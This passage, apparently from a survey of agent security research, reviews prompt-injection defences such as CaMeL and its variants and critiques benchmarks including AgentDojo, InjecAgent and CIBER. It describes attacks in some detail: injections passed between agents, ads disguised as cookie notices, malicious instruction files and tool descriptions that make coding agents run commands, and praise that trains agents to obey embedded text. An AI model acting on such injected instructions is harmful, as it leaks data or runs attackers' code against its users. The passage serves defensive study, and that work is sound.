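Many systems now divide work among agents, with one giving instructions to others. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that protecting each agent with CaMeL does not protect the whole system. In their test, one agent fetched information about job applicants from a database that contained an injected instruction, a second summarised it, and a third sent the summary to a colleague. The first two agents correctly handled the instruction as data, but the second pasted the summary into its request to the third. The third agent's planning model treated the whole request as coming from its user and added an email to an outside address.

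They also proved that, under mild assumptions about what users can ask for, any hierarchy of two or more such agents lacks control-flow integrity if at least one tool returns untrusted data. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each request into a message that the receiving agent's planning model reads and a set of variables whose contents that model cannot see. The interpreter rejects any message that depends on a tool's output, and it keeps the labels attached to values as they pass between agents.

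The researchers divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents and ran 949 attacks on each model:

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Every attack that got past the individual protection had crossed from one agent to another in a request. GPT-5.5 resisted all the attacks unaided, but Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that this does not show immunity, because attackers who adapt to a model have succeeded against every leading model in other tests. Multi-CaMeL also inherits the gap in tracking skipped branches, so its implementation is weaker than its design.

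### Agents that use a screen

In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) applied CaMeL to agents that click on buttons, even though such agents normally look at the screen before each action. The planning model wrote a program with a branch for each situation it predicted, such as a login page or a cookie notice. A quarantined model then identified from the screen which situation applied. The programs averaged 41 tool calls and 213 lines, compared with about five calls and 52 lines on AgentDojo. The agent used 1.88 times as many tokens as an unprotected one.

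Without protection, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 109 of the automatically scored tasks. Under CaMeL, the agent solved 31 of these on the first attempt and 62 in at least one of five attempts. A real user may not know which of five attempts to keep, so 31 is the better guide to everyday use.

Those branches also give an attacker more opportunities. Foerster and colleagues made an advertisement look like a cookie notice, and the agent clicked on it because its program included a step for dismissing cookie notices. They call this branch steering. Control-flow integrity does not prevent it, since the click was in the plan. Policies are little help either, because a click at a screen position has no fixed meaning that a rule could refer to.

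### Checking plans earlier and relaxing them safely

CaMeL discovers a forbidden call only when the program reaches it, by which time the agent may have done a lot of work. CaMeLoT checks the program before it starts. It converts the program into a map of all the paths it could take, and a model checker, a tool that examines every path, looks for one that breaks a rule. An example is

AG(send_money ⇒ ¬recipient_tainted)

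where AG means "at every point on every path". The rule forbids any payment whose recipient came from untrusted data. If the checker finds a violation, it returns the offending path, and the planning model uses it to repair the program.

The checker can also enforce rules about a whole task, such as a requirement to close every support ticket the agent opens. But the contents of the data aren't available to it before the program runs. An email rule of this form would reject the program that writes to Bob, even if nobody has tampered with the notes, because the address comes from the notes. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore leave rules that depend on actual values or permitted readers to CaMeL's checks during the run.

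Other researchers have tried to recover some of the lost flexibility. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system in which the planning model chooses one step at a time and may look inside a variable. If the contents are untrusted, the system restricts what the agent can do afterwards. Kolluri and colleagues added an agent called Prudentia, which takes the policies into account when planning. It can also ask the user to vouch for data. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten actions. Prudentia needed up to 1.9 times fewer human interventions than FIDES, and completed up to 9% more tasks without any intervention.

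Garby and colleagues let the planning model mark in advance which untrusted values the program may treat as trusted. With GPT-5.2, their agent completed 36 of 48 attempts at the banking tasks, twice as many as CaMeL completed with its policies on. Across three models, two of 1,296 attacks succeeded, both on a task in which the user had asked the agent to pay whatever a file specified. The attacker had replaced the file with a different payment request, and the agent paid it. Removing the option to trust such values blocked this attack but also prevented the agent from making the legitimate payment.

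*SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) puts the controls outside the agent. The agent receives a short summary and a reference number in place of each sensitive item. To send something, it submits a complete request, and a separate program carries out exactly the request that the policy approved. With GPT-4o-mini, this agent completed 60.8% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks, compared with 70.1% for an unprotected agent. Its completion rate was about twice what *AgentSys* reports for CaMeL with the same model, and 0.64% of attacks on it succeeded. But SecureClaw gives up control-flow integrity, because its planning model reads summaries of untrusted data and an attacker may still influence which actions it proposes.

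## What published prompt-injection tests measure and omit

CaMeL and SecureClaw both resisted nearly every attack in *AgentDojo*, but those attacks are designed to cause things like a misdirected email or payment, and none is designed to make the agent run a program. The results therefore have little bearing on flaws like those in Flowise and smolagents. Other tests run the agent's code, and a few follow agents that learn from one task to the next. Attack success rates are hard to compare across these tests because each defines a successful attack differently.

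### Simulated tools

AgentDojo simulates an office with email and a calendar, the chat service Slack, a travel agency and an online bank. It pairs each ordinary task with every attacker's goal in the same setting, which gives

40 × 6 + 21 × 5 + 20 × 7 + 16 × 9 = 629

cases. In each one, the tester plants text where an outsider could have written it, such as the body of an email. When the agent has finished, an ordinary program inspects the simulated accounts to see whether the agent did the user's task and whether it met the attacker's goal. The designers did not use a language model as the judge, because an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge too.

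They also recorded how often an agent still completed the user's task during an attack. This matters because an agent that stops working whenever it meets a suspicious email resists the attacker but leaves the task unfinished. In their 2024 tests, most models' completion rates fell by 10 to 25 percentage points under attack.

Even without an attack, every model solved less than 66% of AgentDojo's tasks. Attacks succeeded in under 25% of cases against the best agents, or 8% with an added detector. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, perhaps because weaker ones often failed at the attacker's task too. The models tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are long out of date, but researchers still use AgentDojo. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes a version with more than 900 cases, and *The Surface You Test Is Not the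 Surface That Breaks* (2026) uses AgentDojo to test 13 models from six providers.

*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) tested 30 agents without running any tools. It combined 17 user requests, such as one for reviews of a dentist, with 62 attackers' instructions to get 1,054 cases. Each case assumes that the agent has already looked up the information the user wanted, shows it a result containing the planted instruction, and records what it does next. If the attacker wants the front door unlocked, the attack succeeds as soon as the agent calls the unlocking tool. If the attacker wants medical records, the agent has to request them and then email them, and GPT-4 makes up the records that the request returns.

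An agent based on GPT-4 followed the planted instruction in 24% of cases and in 47% when the researchers added a stock phrase telling it to ignore its earlier instructions. A version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained to call tools followed it in about 7%. These rates exclude replies the researchers could not interpret. These models are also obsolete.

*From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) reports that a third test, Agent Security Bench, produced high average success rates across a large set of tools. *CIBER* (Ba, Li and Li, 2026) describes both Agent Security Bench and AgentDojo as simulated environments.

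This kind of scoring is possible because the tools are fixed in advance. AgentDojo supplies the 74 tools its user tasks need and records a correct sequence of calls for each task. Testers can use that sequence to plant text where the agent will read it. InjecAgent depends even more on its tool list, because it counts an attack as successful only if the agent calls a particular tool. An agent that unlocked a door by writing its own program, instead of calling the listed tool, would be scored as safe.

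### Tests in which the code runs

CIBER tests agents that write code and run it in a Docker container. Its 57,000 cases cover 25 risky operations, such as reading sensitive files. The attacks arrive through the user's request, a tool's output, an invented conversation history or the system prompt. Ba and colleagues judge success mainly by the container's files and processes, because an agent can refuse in words while its code runs anyway.

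They compared two agents. Open Interpreter runs whatever the model writes, while OpenCodeInterpreter checks the syntax tree for forbidden operations and runs the code in a sandbox. They tried GPT-3.5-Turbo in both, which shows what the filter and sandbox added:

| Where the attack arrives | Success on Open Interpreter | Success on OpenCodeInterpreter |
|---|---|---|
| Invented conversation history | 87.1% | 66.9% |
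| Tool output | 69.6% | 72.4% |
| User's request | 67.5% | 62.0% |
| System prompt | 28.5% | 38.0% |
| Average | 63.2% | 60.0% |

Ba and colleagues call the second design a "safety floor", but on average it lowered the success rate by only three points. The tool-output row combines two different attacks. On Open Interpreter, the researchers changed the output that the model read, but on OpenCodeInterpreter they replaced the model's code with the attacker's. The model had no chance to refuse the replaced code, so the OpenCodeInterpreter figure tests only the filter and sandbox, which stopped at most 28% of the harmful code.

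Attacks that described a program's steps in words succeeded more often (62.5%) than those that contained the code (48.4%). Ba and colleagues suggest that a model given a description writes a variant of the code that the filter doesn't recognise, much as happened with Flowise's denylist. Some of the successful attacks are mild, and in one scenario the agent only lists the files in a folder. On average, attacks succeeded 48.0% of the time against GPT-5-mini, the newest model tested, and 69.3% of the time against GPT-4o. OpenAI has since replaced both models.

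*Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested commercial coding editors with 314 attacks from a library that security teams use to check their monitoring. The researchers put the attacks into instruction files of the kind developers download to teach an editor a coding style, then asked the editor to tidy up a project using the file. An attack counted as successful if the editor ran a command that at least partly matched the intended one. In a sample the researchers reviewed by hand, 89.6% of the successful attacks had carried out the whole harmful action.

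When Cursor chose the model automatically, it ran the attacker's commands in 66.9% to 84.1% of cases, depending on the project. On one of those projects, the rate for Claude 4 Sonnet was 69.1% in Cursor and 52.2% in GitHub Copilot, so the rate depended on the editor as well as the model. The researchers ran each case once and let both editors run commands without approval. Many developers use this setting, but it raises the rates. The editors and models date from mid-2025.

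The most recent results on commercial products come from *Red-Teaming Coding Agents from a Tool-Invocation Perspective* (Xie, Luo and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026). The researchers assumed that the user had connected the agent to an MCP server run by the attacker. They extracted each agent's hidden instructions and used them to tailor an attack. Then they asked the agent to write a maze game and counted the attack as successful if the agent tried to run the attacker's command. On six older agent releases, the attack succeeded in 73% of attempts, averaged over 25 combinations of agent and model.

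The revision added newer releases. For four agents, the same two models appear in both rounds, so any change comes mainly from the agent:

| Agent | Claude Sonnet 4, older and newer release | Claude Sonnet 4.5, older and newer release |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 60%, then 0% | 70%, then 0% |
| Cursor | 100%, then 10% | 100%, then 20% |
| Cline | 100%, then 90% | 100%, then 100% |
| Windsurf | 60%, then 50% | 90%, then 100% |

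Claude Code and Cursor now show the model only the names of outside tools at first, so an attacker's full description no longer reaches it automatically. Xie and colleagues attribute the improvement in both agents to this change. The choice of model also made a large difference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 never ran the command in any of the newer releases, while Gemini 3.1 Pro ran it every time in Cline, Windsurf and a sixth agent, Trae. The paper's abstract still presents the attack as working on all six agents, which is true only of the older releases.

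The zeros are less reassuring than they look, because each rests on at most ten attempts. If the true success rate were 26%, ten failures in a row would still happen about one time in 20, since

(1 − 0.26)¹⁰ ≈ 0.05

The newest models in the study, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 among them, have also had successors since.

### Why fixed attacks make defences look better

Most of these tests use attacks that someone wrote before seeing the defence. Let s(a, c) be 1 if attack a succeeds in case c, and 0 if it fails. A test with one fixed attack a₀ reports the average of s(a₀, c) over all the cases. An attacker who can choose from a set A that includes a₀ can achieve the average of

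max s(a, c) over all a in A

which is at least as high. A fixed test therefore gives only a lower bound on what a flexible attacker could do. A developer can also bring that bound down to zero by blocking the one attack, without making the agent much safer.

AgentDojo points out that it is easy to build a weak defence that stops any specific attack. It allows new attacks to be added, and a case to be counted as lost if any attack in a collection succeeds. Many later users have run only the standard attacks, which keeps the results comparable but makes the defences look stronger than they are.

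An attack's wording can greatly affect whether it succeeds. InjecAgent's stock phrase almost doubled the success rate against GPT-4 but cut the rate against Claude 2 from 11.4% to 3.4%, so testing only with the phrase would have made Claude 2 look much safer than it was. Liu, Zhao and colleagues found something similar when they changed the framing of 20 of their attacks but kept the harmful actions the same. One framing succeeded 15 times and another never did. Changing the user's request made little difference.

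The researchers also adapted the attack to a defence that blocks the editor from running commands. They changed it to make the editor write the harmful command into the project's source code, which the editor did in 277 of 314 cases. The developer would then run the command while testing the program, without seeing an approval prompt for it.

Xie and colleagues compared their tailored attack with standard ones. Their attack worked 73% of the time on the 25 older combinations, while AgentDojo's attack text, rewritten to ask for the same command, failed on all of them. The comparison exaggerates the benefit of tailoring, because they put the standard text only in the tool's description, whereas AgentDojo normally puts it in the data a tool returns. Their own attack worked in about 10% of attempts when they confined it to the description. The text's placement evidently matters at least as much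 as its content. Xie and colleagues also cite a 2025 study, two of whose authors had worked on InjecAgent, in which adaptive attacks got past many existing defences.

An attacker can also learn from failures. In *EvoSkill Injection*, a language model tried to plant harmful skills in an agent and revised its approach after each failure. It succeeded on the first attempt in 18.8% of cases and within four attempts in 51.6%. Retrying alone would have raised the success rate, but a real attacker can also revise the attack between attempts.

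A detector tested against only one version of an attack may miss others. Two scanners that inspect tools caught Xie and colleagues' attack on all six agents, but the researchers had not tried to hide it and left open whether a disguised version would get through. The scanner tested against EvoMAL also did well until the attacker changed one line.

### Agents that change between tasks

Lin and colleagues observe that security research usually assumes an agent's model, memory and tools stay fixed after deployment. A test result for an agent that learns may therefore go out of date even if nobody updates the software.

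Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Appreciation Teaches Unauthorized Execution* that ordinary use can be enough to cause this. Suppose the office manager often asks the agent to read a colleague's note and do what it says, and thanks it afterwards. The agent may learn to do whatever a note says, and later carry out the instructions in a supplier's note when the manager asks only for a summary.

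The researchers reproduced this with OpenClaw, using five tasks that involved files, email and Slack. They tested the agent, let it learn from a simulated user's feedback on other files and messages, and repeated the tests. When the agent learned by writing skills, the injections' success rate rose by 14.0 to 48.8 percentage points, depending on the model. For GPT-OSS-120B, it rose from 4.7% to 53.5% after only 12 practice conversations. Retraining the model on the feedback raised the rate by 3.0 to 39.3 points. The attacker had no influence over the learning in either case.

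The rate depended on what the user praised. With Qwen3.8-27B, it was 35.8% after learning, but fell to 5.8% when the researchers added conversations in which the user thanked the agent for leaving an embedded task alone. Marking outside text as data, a standard defence, only roughly halved the rate. The skills in these tests were written instructions, not programs, so the study does not show whether learning would also make an agent more willing to run an attacker's code.

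EvoSkill Injection used a more direct attack, in which a malicious user praised a harmful reply and told the agent to save it as a skill. Later requests sounded innocent but resembled the saved skill. With GPT-4o-mini, the share of harmful replies rose from 5.5% to 32.5% in Voyager, an agent that stores its skills as code, and by smaller amounts in two other agents. A language model judged the replies as text, so these figures do not measure whether harmful code ran.

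The table puts the same questions to each test:

| Test | Does the agent write code? | Does the code run? | Can the agent add tools or modules? | Does learned or stored state carry over to later tasks? | Is the sandbox under test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | No | No | No | No | No |
| InjecAgent | No | No | No | No | No |
| CIBER | Yes | Yes | It can import modules | No, only an invented history | Partly, along with a filter |
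| Your AI, My Shell | Yes | Yes | It can install packages | No | No |
| Xie and colleagues | Yes | Yes | The tester adds one tool server | No | No |
| Wang and colleagues | Not scored | Not scored | It adds written skills | Yes | No |
| EvoSkill Injection | Some skills are code | Not scored | It adds skills | Yes | No |

The published tests either discard what the agent has learned or do not score the code it runs. Liu, Zhao and colleagues included attacks designed to survive a restart, and 62.7% of them succeeded. But they opened a fresh editor for every case, so they measured whether the command ran, not whether its effects lasted. EvoMAL comes closest to filling this gap, since its agents wrote, ran and kept tools over several rounds. Roesner and Kohno checked their self-modifying agents on held-out tasks. Neither study set out to test a sandbox. There are separate tests for sandboxes,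 including SandboxEval, which Ba and colleagues list as a test of the infrastructure that runs the code.

CIBER cannot show how much import controls help on their own, because it measures OpenCodeInterpreter's syntax filter and sandbox together. A clearer test would run the same attacks with each control switched off in turn.

Researchers who study how well agents learn have already built some of the other parts. In *Tool-Genesis*, Xia, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent can write a working tool from a loose description, and found that small early flaws can grow into large failures when the agent uses the tool. *PAST-Bench* (2026) clears the agent's context between sessions, so any improvement has to come from something the agent saved. A security test could use the same method to trace an attack to a saved file, even if the harm appeared several tasks later.

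Most of these results also make it hard to tell how much a defence hinders an agent that is meant to improve. For instance, a test that counted only successful attacks would miss the good tools that an agent loses to the quarantine proposed for EvoMAL. The defensive prompts in EvoSkill Injection also made the agents refuse more requests. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) goes further by using AgentDojo on agents that learn and reporting a joint score for usefulness and security. It also rechecks tasks the agent could already do, to see whether a new lesson has made it worse at them. In its tests of tool use, however, the agent can change its instructions and memory but not its tools, so the score does not cover agents that write their own tools.
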